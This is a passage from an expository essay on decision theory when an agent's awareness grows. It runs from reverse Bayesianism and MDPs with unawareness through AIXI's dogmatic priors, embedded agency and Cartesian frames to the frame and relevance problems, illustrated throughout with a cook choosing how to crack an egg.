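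The rule also means that the new possibility can reverse the cook's choice between the saucer and the bowl only if the two acts fare differently in it. The saucer used to lead by 0.6. If both acts are equally good ways to deal with a hard-boiled egg, the saucer now leads by 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. But the rule does not explain where the 0.1 came from. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, note that it does not fully determine the new probabilities, and they add a further assumption to narrow them down.

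### When the old ratios should change

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, regard the ratio rule as arguably sound in Karni and Vierø's own setting, where each state specifies a consequence for every act and a state added by expansion excludes all the old ones. But they offer counterexamples to it as a general requirement of rationality. They argue that the rule can fail because a new possibility can change how an agent understands the old ones. Suppose a cook notices a bad smell and thinks an egg is probably rotten, then realises that the smell might be coming from a cheese on the same shelf. The probability that the egg is good should now rise relative to the probability that it is rotten, because the smell is weaker evidence of rot. The ratio rule would leave that ratio unchanged.

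In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) loosen the original model so that a discovery can rule out some of the old states. Steele and Stefánsson restrict the ratio rule to pairs of propositions for which the new possibility is not evidence for one over the other.

In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2020) uses two cases to argue that no such restriction will work. In the first, you are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give probability 0.5 to Bob and 0.5 to the landlord. Since Bob is the only tenant you know of, you also give 0.5 to "the singer is a tenant". Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. If the ratio between "Bob" and "a tenant" has to stay at 1 to 1, the other tenant gets zero probability. Steele and Stefánsson's restriction avoids this, because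 the new possibility favours "a tenant" over "Bob". It still keeps the landlord and Bob equally likely, so you might end up with 0.4 for each and 0.2 for the other tenant, which seems reasonable.

In the second case, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You give 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to tails, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Then you learn that some coins have Stonehenge there instead. This case has the same formal structure as the first, with heads corresponding to the landlord, the lion to Bob and Stonehenge to the other tenant. The restricted rule therefore keeps heads and the lion equally likely, so if Stonehenge gets 0.2, heads falls to 0.4. But because the coin is fair, heads should stay at 0.5, and the lion and Stonehenge should share the rest.

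The two cases differ only in what you know about coins and flats. A new design on one side of a coin does not make the coin more likely to land on that side, whereas a new tenant is one more person who might be singing. No rule based only on the list of possibilities and their probabilities can distinguish the cases. Mahtani proposes to also consider the attitudes agents are already disposed to have towards propositions they have not yet thought of. That seems to be the right approach, but it means that the background needed to settle the matter is in neither the old list nor the new one.

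A defender of the ratio rule could reply that you should have listed the possibilities for the coin as "heads" and "tails" from the start. Stonehenge would then refine "tails", and heads would stay at 0.5. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends the view that all growth in awareness is refinement, and concludes that orthodox Bayesianism can accommodate it. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) similarly describes how agents can reason about their own unawareness by reserving an event for "that which is not yet understood", which each discovery then divides further.

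A cook who works this way keeps a column headed "something else", with a probability of perhaps 0.1, and takes the hard-boiled egg out of that column on thinking of it. Filling in the column beforehand is difficult, because the cook needs a utility for using the bowl if something unforeseen is the case, and can base it only on how kitchen surprises have usually turned out. That average doesn't determine which of the old states a particular discovery should draw its probability from. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to Mahtani's cases by separating two stages, in which the agent first revises the space of possibilities and then extends its beliefs to the new space. He argues that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second. The coin example supports him, since the right probabilities follow easily once it is clear that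 Stonehenge is a kind of tails.

Despite these objections, theorists continue to use the rule. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) applies it to an agent who samples objects and sometimes meets one of a new kind. The discovery doesn't change the relative likelihoods the agent assigns to the familiar kinds. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) addresses cases where someone else reveals the new possibility. For example, a builder might tell a client that the ground may be rocky and the job more expensive than the client had thought. The builder may have an interest in saying so, so the disclosure is itself evidence about the builder's costs. The model therefore preserves the old ratios only among the types of builder that the client cannot rule out after the disclosure. It also requires the client to be wary, which means giving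 some probability to at least some of the newly revealed types, but it doesn't specify how much.

### Discovering new acts

An agent may also be unaware of something it could do. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) studies this with a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly. It consists of a set of situations, the acts available in each, the probability that an act leads from one situation to another, and a reward for each step. In the paper's version, the agent knows only some of the acts, but it can always choose a special act, "explore", which may reveal a new one. In chess, for example, exploring would correspond to thinking.

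How well the agent can do depends on a function D. If one act remains undiscovered, D(1, t) is the probability of finding it on attempt t, given that all earlier attempts failed. This probability rises with each failure for someone feeling for the power button on a new phone, because less of the surface remains to be searched. It falls for a mathematician looking for a proof that may not exist. Halpern and colleagues prove that an agent can learn to act near-optimally if the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + … is infinite. No method can guarantee near-optimal results if the sum is finite, no single attempt is certain to succeed, and the missing act would improve on the known ones.

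For example, let D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)². The first attempt succeeds with probability 1/4, the second with 1/9 and the third with 1/16. The probability that t attempts all fail is (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)), which is 0.75 after one attempt and about 0.501 after 500, and never falls below one half. An agent that explores for ever therefore has no more than an even chance of finding the act, even if it knows that exactly one act is missing and what reward it would bring. If instead every attempt succeeds with probability 0.01, the agent starts off much worse, but after 500 attempts the probability that it has found nothing is below 1 per cent.

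Halpern and colleagues give an algorithm that succeeds whenever success is possible. In each situation the agent explores a fixed number of times, calculated from D. It doesn't need to know how many acts or situations there are, because it starts with low guesses and keeps raising them. If the sum grows like the logarithm of the number of attempts, the time needed is polynomial in the size of the problem and the accuracy required, but if it grows like the logarithm of that logarithm, the time may be exponential.

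This makes it possible to determine when it is worth looking for something the agent has not thought of, which could not be done in a small world. But doing so requires D, which the algorithm takes as an input. D is easy to supply when the agent searches at random through a finite and well-understood set of movements, as in Halpern and colleagues' example of learning to fly a helicopter. It is much harder to supply for a cook wondering whether there is a better way to use an old egg. The cook would need to estimate how much there is to discover about eggs and how quickly someone who keeps thinking about them runs out of ideas. If that estimate is wrong, the cook may stop too early or keep looking for something that isn't there.

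In the model, the agent can also perform a new act as soon as it discovers it, though it still has to learn the act's effects by trying it. This is plainly wrong for a cook who discovers that people flip omelettes. It is more reasonable for Halpern and colleagues' robots, where an act is a useful sequence of basic movements. A humanoid robot may have more than 20 degrees of freedom, and its designers cannot practically program the right sequence for walking over uneven rocks. Once the robot has found such a sequence, it can walk on the rocks, so discovering the act is nearly the same as learning how to perform it. Even so, the model represents this ability only as a new item on the list of acts, just as the omelette table did with cracking an egg.

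## Agents that act over time, and agents inside their environment

Savage's cook chooses once, from a table that already covers everything that may follow, but most agents act, see what happens and act again. A model of such an agent needs an **environment**, which is everything in the model that is outside the agent and produces observations or outcomes in response to its acts. Mathematically, the environment is a function that takes what the agent has done so far and returns a probability for each thing the agent might see next.

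### What the state has to contain

The usual model is the Markov decision process, which Halpern and colleagues used for their robots. Write P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that act a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) for the reward. A state here is a way the world might be at one moment. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state, V(s), is the most that the agent can expect to collect from there on:

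V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

The sum runs over every state s′ that might come next. Since each state's value depends on the values of other states, one finds them by solving the equations for all the states together.

Suppose a cook's refrigerator is either stocked with eggs or empty. On a stocked morning the cook makes an omelette, for a reward of 10, and half the time this uses up the eggs. On an empty morning the cook can have toast, for 3, or skip breakfast and go shopping, for −2, which fills the refrigerator for the next day. With γ = 0.9, the stocked state has a value of about 62.8 and the empty state about 54.5. Shopping is the better choice on an empty morning, because toast today and shopping tomorrow would be worth 3 + 0.9 × 54.5, or about 52. In a decision table for that morning alone, toast would score 5 more than shopping.

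These equations hold only if the model meets the **Markov condition**: given the present state and act, nothing earlier affects the probabilities of what comes next. The cook's model fails this condition if eggs come in boxes that make exactly two omelettes. Half of all omelettes still finish a box, but it is always the second from the box, so the chance that today's omelette does depends on whether the cook has already made one from that box. The cook can repair the model by splitting "stocked" into two states, "two omelettes left" (value 64.1) and "one omelette left" (value 60.1), so that the state includes everything relevant from the past.

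Someone had to notice that the number of omelettes mattered and the colour of the box did not. Choosing the state variables means deciding what the agent can safely forget about the past, and the equations don't determine that choice. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that researchers who study learning from rewards usually assume that the environment defines the states and that the agent observes them directly. It also criticises the field for having a standard model of the environment but not of the agent.

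A partially observable Markov decision process drops the assumption of direct observation. The agent receives an observation o whose probability O(o | s) depends on the hidden state, and keeps a probability for each state, called its belief. After act a and observation o, its new belief in s′ is proportional to

O(o | s′) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

where b(s) is its old belief in s. Say the cook has forgotten whether the box holds one omelette's worth or two, and gives each 0.5. The cook lifts the box, which feels heavy with probability 0.8 if there are two and 0.3 if there is one. If it does feel heavy, the probability of two rises to 0.4 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.73. The belief now does the job of the state, because it sums up everything relevant that the cook has observed. But the cook needs to know beforehand what the hidden states could be and how boxes of eggs feel.

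A modeler can avoid choosing state variables by treating the whole history of acts and observations as the state, so that nothing relevant is missing. But no history occurs twice, so the agent cannot learn from repetition unless it can tell which histories are alike.

### A prior over every computable environment

AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, relies on its prior for this. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives a simplified version in one line. At step k, AIXI takes the act

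aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here o and r are the observation and reward at each step, m is AIXI's last step, and U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each program q is a possible environment, which takes in acts and puts out observations and rewards. The last sum covers the programs that would have produced exactly what AIXI has seen so far, followed by some possible future. It weights each program by 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so a 10-bit program has eight times the weight of a 13-bit one. The bracket adds up the rewards still to come. The alternating maxima and sums mean that AIXI picks the best act, averages over the observations and rewards that might follow, picks the best act after that, and so on until step m.

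This is expected utility with a column for every program. AIXI learns by eliminating programs that conflict with its observations, and its predictions depend mostly on the short programs that remain. It doesn't need to be given states, objects or rules. Hutter says that AIXI is "born" with essentially no knowledge of our world, and that whatever ontology it has is implicit in the remaining programs. AIXI is incomputable, but he reports that an approximation learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats AIXI as the upper bound on a formal measure of intelligence. This measure averages an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight.

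If this worked, it would be a serious answer to the worry about background, since an agent could start with almost none and learn the rest. Hutter claimed in 2012 that the theory was complete, unlike Bayesian statistics, which leaves open the choice of prior. But someone must still choose a machine, because the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, just as the length of a recipe depends on the language and on which techniques already have names. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, his fuller treatment, Hutter says that the prior depends "slightly" on this choice.

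The choice of universal machine has a fairly small effect on prediction. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so changing the machine changes the number of mistakes a predictor makes on a computable sequence by no more than a constant. For some years, it was an open question whether this also holds for agents that act.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it does not carry over. Their proof starts with any computable policy π, a rule that gives an act for every history, and an ordinary universal mixture of environments ξ, with all values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They build one further environment, ν, which behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from π. They then form a new mixture that gives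 ν a weight of ½ and ξ a weight of ε/2, for some small number ε. The new mixture still includes every computable environment, so it is as universal as the old one, and it corresponds to some choice of machine.

Suppose ε is 0.01. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights, and ν keeps about 99 per cent of the total. Departing from π could earn reward only if ν is false, so its expected reward is at most 0.01 ÷ 1.01, or about 0.0099. Following π has the same expected reward as it would under ξ alone. AIXI therefore follows π as long as the expected future reward of doing so stays above 0.01, even if another policy would be much better. Leike and Hutter call this a **dogmatic prior**. In one of their examples, AIXI has to predict a sequence of bits and follows a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse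 than guessing at random. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to classes of environments that do not contain the mixture itself.

A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, so a bad prior causes only a limited number of mistakes. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never correct a bad prior. For example, a cook who finds porridge tolerable and is nearly certain that any other breakfast brings permanent ruin will eat porridge every morning and never test that belief.

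Most people would try the egg, because they know that small departures from a routine are rarely catastrophic and have some idea which ones might be. They learned this from upbringing, from other people's stories and perhaps from evolution. AIXI has to get this knowledge from the weights on its programs. Its background assumptions are therefore in the prior instead of the decision table, which makes them much harder to inspect, because nobody can search an infinite list of programs for a particular assumption.

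The theorem shows that some universal priors are this bad, but it doesn't show that a sensible programmer would pick one by accident. Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but they don't define a natural machine, and they report that an earlier attempt to do so failed. Requiring that programs for an ordinary machine need only a few extra bits to run on the chosen one wouldn't exclude the dogmatic machine, which needs at most 7 when ε is 0.01. Translation in the other direction takes roughly as many bits as it takes to describe the two settings, π and ε, and the ordinary machine, so a simple dogma adds few bits. Either test would also require someone to decide which machine counts as ordinary.

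An agent can escape the dogma if it explores more than its prior recommends. Leike and Hutter mention an existing method that does this and comes close to optimal behaviour on average in every computable environment, whichever machine it uses. However, the agent has to try things it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Exploring is safe if the agent can recover from every mistake, and they note that in one class of Markov decision processes where this is true, dogmatic priors do no lasting harm, provided the agent looks far enough ahead. But whether mistakes are recoverable is itself a background fact, and some environments, such as a kitchen with a gas stove, allow mistakes that can't be undone.

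A teacher could also help by forcing AIXI to depart from π. If a single departure brought any reward, it would refute ν and leave AIXI with the ordinary mixture. Hutter had already written that AIXI would need a guiding teacher at first, because a robot that ran on it would otherwise "simply run out of battery". The teacher would supply what the prior lacks, and would have to know which lessons to give.

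### The player and the game

The models so far assume a clear boundary between agent and environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) questions this assumption by comparing two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pictures. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never needs to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy, who is "playing real life", is part of her environment, so her decisions are also facts about it.

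Demski and Garrabrant list four ways in which an **embedded agent**, one that is part of the environment it reasons about, differs from Alexei. It has no well-defined channels for input and output. It is smaller than its environment, so it can't store a complete model of it. It can reason about itself and improve itself. It is made of the same sort of parts as everything else, so those parts can break or work against each other. AIXI resembles Alexei in all four respects. It is uncomputable and considers only computable environments, so none of them contains AIXI.

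Savage's cook also resembles Alexei, because acts are not among the states in Savage's model. The cook can assign a probability to the egg being rotten, but not to using the bowl.

### Acts as propositions

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, sets out two requirements for a framework that treats the agent as part of the world:

- **Richness**: the model includes every proposition that the agent can meaningfully consider, including propositions about itself.
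- **Austerity**: the model includes only events that the agent thinks are genuinely possible.

According to the post, Savage's framework fails both. It cannot assign a probability to "I will use the bowl." It also makes the agent rank the odd acts that Savage's theorem requires, such as one that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't.

The post recommends the framework that Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. It has a single collection of propositions, closed under "and", "or" and "not", and the agent's acts are simply propositions that it can make true. Every proposition except a contradiction has a probability P and a desirability U, which measures how welcome it would be to learn that the proposition is true. If X and Y cannot both be true, and at least one of them has some probability, then

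U(X or Y) = [P(X) · U(X) + P(Y) · U(Y)] ÷ [P(X) + P(Y)]

Suppose the egg is good with probability 0.8, and the cook, who knows their own habits, assigns probability 0.6 to using the bowl and 0.4 to using the saucer, whatever the condition of the egg. "I use the bowl" then divides into "bowl and good egg", with probability 0.48 and desirability 10, and "bowl and rotten egg", with probability 0.12 and desirability 0. Its desirability is (0.48 × 10) ÷ 0.6 = 8, the same as in Savage's table. The desirability of "I use the saucer" is 8.6, which also matches the table. "I use the bowl or the saucer" has a desirability of 8.24. This figure depends on how likely the cook is to do each, which Savage's table does not include. It could matter to someone deciding the night before whether to buy spare eggs.

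Several readers of the post objected. One argued that Savage's framework can also be rich if its terms are stretched, since a "state" can be whatever combines with an act to give a consequence. That works for the spare eggs, because tonight's cook can list tomorrow's carelessness as a state, but it does not give the cook a probability for the act now under consideration. The same reader thought that Jeffrey and Bolker require more than Savage does, because the agent must supply preferences over a more structured set of objects. Another saw no need for Bolker's representation theorem and its many assumptions, since one could adopt the formula above as an axiom alongside the axioms of probability. The authors conceded in one reply that, without extra conditions, preferences in this framework do not determine a unique set of probabilities.

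A more awkward objection concerns austerity. Suppose the cook becomes certain of using the saucer. "I use the bowl" then has probability 0, so the formula for its desirability gives 0 ÷ 0, and austerity removes it from the model. Yet the cook may be certain of using the saucer precisely because the bowl would be worse. The paper's reply is that much talk about what one should have done is really about the future. If someone picks the room with $0 and says "I should have gone into the other one", the remark is useful as a lesson for the next pair of rooms. This is a fair account of regret, but it is less convincing for a choice that will never recur.

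Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent's knowledge of itself can cause a worse problem than an undefined value. Their agent cares only about money and can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own program and searches for proofs about the outcome of each act. Let S be the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". The agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof of S, and otherwise takes the $10.

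Suppose S had a proof. The agent would find it and take the $5. The first half of S would then be true, and so would the second half, because in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of S would make S true, and the agent can prove this. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, anyone who can prove that a proof of a sentence would make it true can also prove the sentence. S therefore has a proof, and the agent takes the $5 if it searches for long enough.

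Leaving the agent slightly unsure of its own actions does not solve the problem. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always goes left and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Going right would therefore be terrible news, so it goes left. A person in the same position knows that turning right is ordinary and need not mean that anything is wrong with them, but no formula in this section provides that knowledge.

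### Putting AIXI in its own world

Hutter has since worked on versions of AIXI that treat its acts as part of what it predicts. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes the most direct version, joint AIXI, which uses one universal distribution for the whole sequence of acts and observations. Wyeth and Hutter show that, for some sequences of choices, joint AIXI never learns to predict its reward, even when the reward is just the bit it has chosen. However, an adversary picks those choices, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever make them. Wyeth and Hutter also prove that a standard rescaling of the probabilities lets the distribution learn any deterministic environment. They view an earlier design, reflective AIXI, more favorably because it can include agents like itself among its hypotheses, though it still assumes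 unlimited computation.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, 2025) describes agents that have beliefs about whole universes, each containing the agent, and that predict their own acts along with everything else. What such an agent does can then be evidence about what similar agents will do. As an illustration, suppose two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. In Savage's table, with the other copy's choice as the state, defecting is better in both columns. But if the agent thinks its copy will match its choice with probability q, cooperating has a desirability of 3q and defecting has a desirability of 4 − 3q, so cooperating is better when q is above two thirds.

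Decision theorists have long disputed whether it is rational to count one's own act as evidence in this way. Defenders of causal decision theory say it isn't, since the act doesn't cause the copy to do anything. Even so, "the other player is a copy of me" is a background fact about the agent's place in the world. A framework that assigns probabilities to the agent's own acts can represent how that fact bears on the choice, which Savage's framework cannot do with these columns.

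The predictions of these agents converge on the truth if the true universe is among their hypotheses, a condition known as a grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues meet it with a wide class of hypotheses that includes all computable universes and gives simpler ones more weight. This solves the problem of the agent's place in the world, but it again requires a measure of simplicity and unlimited computation. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) treats the agent as a program that the environment runs, and uses the environment itself as the machine for measuring complexity. This choice is less arbitrary than most, and a theorist looking at the whole arrangement from outside can use it, but an agent inside would have to find out which machine it is running on.

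### Moving the boundary

One can draw the boundary between an agent and its environment in several places. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) gives the example of a thermostat, which may or may not count as an agent depending on choices such as where one draws its boundary. Agent and environment are also mathematically symmetric. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) observes that swapping the set of acts with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent.

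Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, offer a way to compare different boundaries. A **Cartesian frame** over a set W of possible worlds consists of a set A of acts, a set E of environments, and a function that gives the world a · e in W that results when the agent takes act a in environment e. It is a decision matrix without probabilities, and the worlds can be numbers for how much the agent likes each outcome. Here is the cook's choice with the manner of cracking the egg on the agent's side (the numbers are illustrative):

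| | Egg good | Egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Bowl, clean break | 10 | 0 |
| Bowl, shell falls in | 4 | 0 |
| Saucer, clean break | 9 | 7 |
| Saucer, shell falls in | 8 | 7 |

An operation that Garrabrant and colleagues call externalizing moves part of the agent's choice into the environment. Applied to the cracking, it gives:

| | Good, clean | Good, shell | Rotten, clean | Rotten, shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
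| Bowl | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Saucer | 9 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

The worlds are the same and only the boundary has moved. The last two columns are now identical, and the theory treats a frame with duplicate rows or columns as equivalent to the frame without them. Internalizing moves the boundary the other way. An agent can also "commit", which deletes the rows for acts it gives up, or "assume", which deletes the columns for environments it sets aside. If the cook assumes a clean break, the two "shell" columns disappear, leaving the bowl and saucer rows of the original omelette table. Savage silently held background facts fixed before he drew up his table, whereas here doing so is a definite step that one can write down and undo.

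Garrabrant and colleagues leave probabilities for later work, but adding some shows that the better choice can depend on where the boundary between agent and environment is drawn. Suppose the egg is good with probability 0.9. In the first frame, the cook would naturally choose a clean break, so the bowl is worth 9 and the saucer 8.8, as before. In the second, if shell falls in 30 per cent of the time whether or not the egg is good, the bowl is worth 7.38 and the saucer 8.53, so the saucer is now better. Neither frame contains information about which of them describes this cook.

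Frames also need a set of worlds to start from. Garrabrant and colleagues can coarsen that set, for instance by merging an apple and an orange into "fruit" for someone who likes them equally, and they hope that such tools will help with Savage's problem of small worlds. The merger is harmless because of that person's preferences, but somebody has to know those preferences before making it. An embedded agent needs this kind of judgement more than Alexei does, because it is smaller than its world and has to leave most of it out. Demski and Garrabrant's open problems include how an agent should move between descriptions of the world at different levels, and what it should do when it finds that its goals rest on the wrong description. Embedding therefore includes the agent's own acts, copies and limits in the model, but describing the problem remains at least as hard as before.

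For Garrabrant and colleagues, as for Bradley, an act has to be within the agent's power, so the choice between the cook's two frames depends on know-how. The first matrix suits a practised cook and the second a beginner. When the beginner learns to crack eggs, the cracking moves from the environment to the agent. A theorist can describe this change exactly, as internalizing, but the beginner brings it about by practising.

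## How an agent picks out what is relevant

An agent can have all the background facts it needs and still fail to use them. A cook may know that there was a power cut on Tuesday, that refrigerators warm up without power and that eggs spoil when warm, and still break an egg into the bowl without connecting these facts. The cook also knows thousands of things that have nothing to do with the egg, such as the rules of chess and the neighbours' names. To choose well, the cook has to think of the power cut without going through all the rest. Research on this problem grew out of a narrower one in artificial intelligence, how to tell a program what its actions leave unchanged.

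### What an act leaves alone

In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes set out the **situation calculus**, a way of describing actions and their results in formal logic. In it, a situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody could write one down in full, so a program has only some facts about a situation and deduces others from them.

McCarthy and Hayes tried to prove that someone could get into conversation with a friend by looking up the friend's number and dialling it. They could not prove that the person still had a telephone after looking up the number. Although nothing in their axioms would make the telephone vanish, the axioms did not rule it out. They had to add assumptions about what looking up a number leaves unchanged. The need for such assumptions is the **frame problem** in its narrow form. Since most acts leave most facts unchanged,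 a program with 10 acts and 20 changeable facts may need up to 200 axioms (10 × 20) about what does not change.

A Markov decision process has no such gap, because it gives a probability for every next state. But 20 yes-or-no facts make 2²⁰ states, more than a million, and someone has to supply the probabilities for every act in each state. Logical axioms were attractive because they seemed to allow a much shorter description.

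Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, offered what his subtitle calls "a simple solution (sometimes)". It has one axiom, known as a **successor-state axiom**, for each changeable fact F:

F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ [F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s)]

Here do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing act a in situation s. The condition γ⁺ covers every way the act could make F true, and γ⁻ covers every way it could make F false. For example, the stove is on after an act if and only if the act turned it on, or it was already on and the act did not turn it off. Breaking an egg does neither, so the stove stays as it was, and no separate axiom about eggs and stoves is needed. For 20 facts and 10 acts, Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, counts 30 axioms: one for each fact, and one for each act to state the conditions that make it possible. He compares this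 with 400 under the old method, where he counts facts that stay true separately from facts that stay false.

The saving depends on the assumption that γ⁺ and γ⁻ leave nothing out. *Explanation Closure, Action Closure* gives the example of a wall that changes colour if and only if someone paints or wallpapers it, an assumption that fails if a kitchen fire discolours the wall. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, uses a murder mystery in which a nephew pours milk into his aunt's tea, and she drinks it and dies. The tea was harmless beforehand, so the milk must have been poisonous. Under his axiom, a person is alive after an act if and only if they were alive before it and the act was not their drinking something poisonous. This implies that the aunt survived the pouring of the milk, which the original axioms could not establish, but also that nobody ever dies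 of anything except poison. In the story a diagnosis has already settled the cause of death, but in other cases the axiom would wrongly rule out causes such as a heart attack.

Reiter's method also requires that acts happen one at a time, have definite results, take no time and have no hidden side effects. Other researchers have developed logics with a default rule that an act changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. With Reiter's axioms, a program may still have to carry each fact forward past each act separately. Thielscher avoids this by treating the state as a single collection of facts, so that an act only removes some facts and adds others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* concludes that the narrow problem is "more-or-less solved". A programmer who knows what each act affects can now write that down briefly, and the program can assume that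 everything else stays the same.

### Anything might matter

Philosophers took up the task still left to the programmer, which was deciding what is relevant. In his essay *Cognitive Wheels*, Daniel Dennett imagines a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out of the room. It knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but it hasn't worked out that the bomb will come too. Its designers build a second robot that checks the consequences of its plans. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. They program a third to tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, ignoring thousands of consequences that it has found to be irrelevant, when the bomb goes off.

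The **relevance problem** is how an agent that knows a lot can find what is relevant to its current action without examining everything it knows. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that the agent cannot solve this by limiting its search in advance to one part of its knowledge, because anything it knows might be relevant to anything else. For example, a strike at a power station normally has nothing to do with breakfast, but it matters if it cut the power to the refrigerator.

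Speed alone would not solve the problem. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, but only after someone has thought to search for them. Relevance also changes with the task. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, the relevant fact is that the cup is ready to fill if the robot is making tea, or that the shelf underneath is now bare if it is cleaning.

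Fodor also questioned the idea that acts leave most things unchanged. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on. Switching the refrigerator off then changes a fact about every particle in the universe. Reiter's approach can handle this with one successor-state axiom. But the example shows that most facts stay the same only if the list of facts is a sensible one, and choosing that list is part of describing the problem.

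Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, regards the philosophers' objections as only superficially related to the original problem. Reiter's axioms do leave out the question of what the cook should think about, but the two problems are connected, because whoever writes γ⁺ and γ⁻ must already have worked out which acts could affect which facts.

### Dreyfus's regress

An agent can store judgements about what is relevant. In 1973 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky proposed that programs keep their everyday knowledge in "frames" (unrelated to Cartesian frames). A frame is a data structure for a stereotyped situation, such as a child's birthday party, with slots for the details and default values for whatever the program has not observed. A program with the birthday-party frame can expect presents without considering everything it knows about parcels.

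The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that this only postpones the difficulty. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, and Salay, in *Why Dreyfus' Frame Problem Argument Cannot Justify Anti-Representational AI*, quote different versions of his argument, which together run as follows:

1. A program has to find, among everything it has stored, the facts that bear on the present situation.
2. Which facts those are depends on the kind of situation, so the program must choose the right frame.
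3. It can recognise a birthday party only by certain features, such as people exchanging gifts.
4. Which features count, and as what, depends on the wider situation. Two dots in a picture are eyes only if they are part of a face, and a program should expect faces in a home but not among clouds.
5. To recognise the wider situation, the program needs a further frame or rule, and steps 3 and 4 apply to that one as well.
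6. Every rule therefore needs another to determine when it applies, and the program never gets to the facts it was looking for.

Salay distinguishes this regress, which would make even a complete set of relevance rules useless, from Fodor's point, which implies that no one can write a complete set. Early programs escaped both problems because they worked in microworlds, which resemble Savage's small worlds. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, for instance, obeyed commands about a simplified world of blocks, in which its designer could anticipate everything that might matter. According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Winograd later lost faith in extending such programs to everyday life because it was difficult to formalise the background that determines which goals and strategies are relevant.

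Step 5 seems too strong. A program can apply a rule without consulting another rule about when to apply it, just as a smoke alarm goes off without first detecting that it is in a kitchen. The regress stops wherever some mechanism simply responds, though the response may be inappropriate, as when burnt toast sets off the alarm. The argument does establish that selecting relevant facts must end in something that no further rule selects, but it leaves open whether such a mechanism could work well in as many different situations as people cope with. Dreyfus thought that in people this mechanism is skilled coping without mental representations. Salay replies that Dreyfus's argument excludes only representations that are cut off from an agent's dealings with its surroundings.

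### Screening off

Decision theorists can offer something more discriminating than a smoke alarm, because a probability model includes an exact definition of relevance. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Suppose a power cut can spoil an egg only by warming the refrigerator. The graph then has an arrow from "power cut" to "warm refrigerator" and another from there to "rotten egg", and

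P(rotten | warm, power cut) = P(rotten | warm)

Once the cook knows whether the refrigerator warmed up, the power cut makes no further difference to the probability that the egg is rotten. The refrigerator's temperature **screens off** the power cut, so the cook can forget the power cut without losing accuracy.

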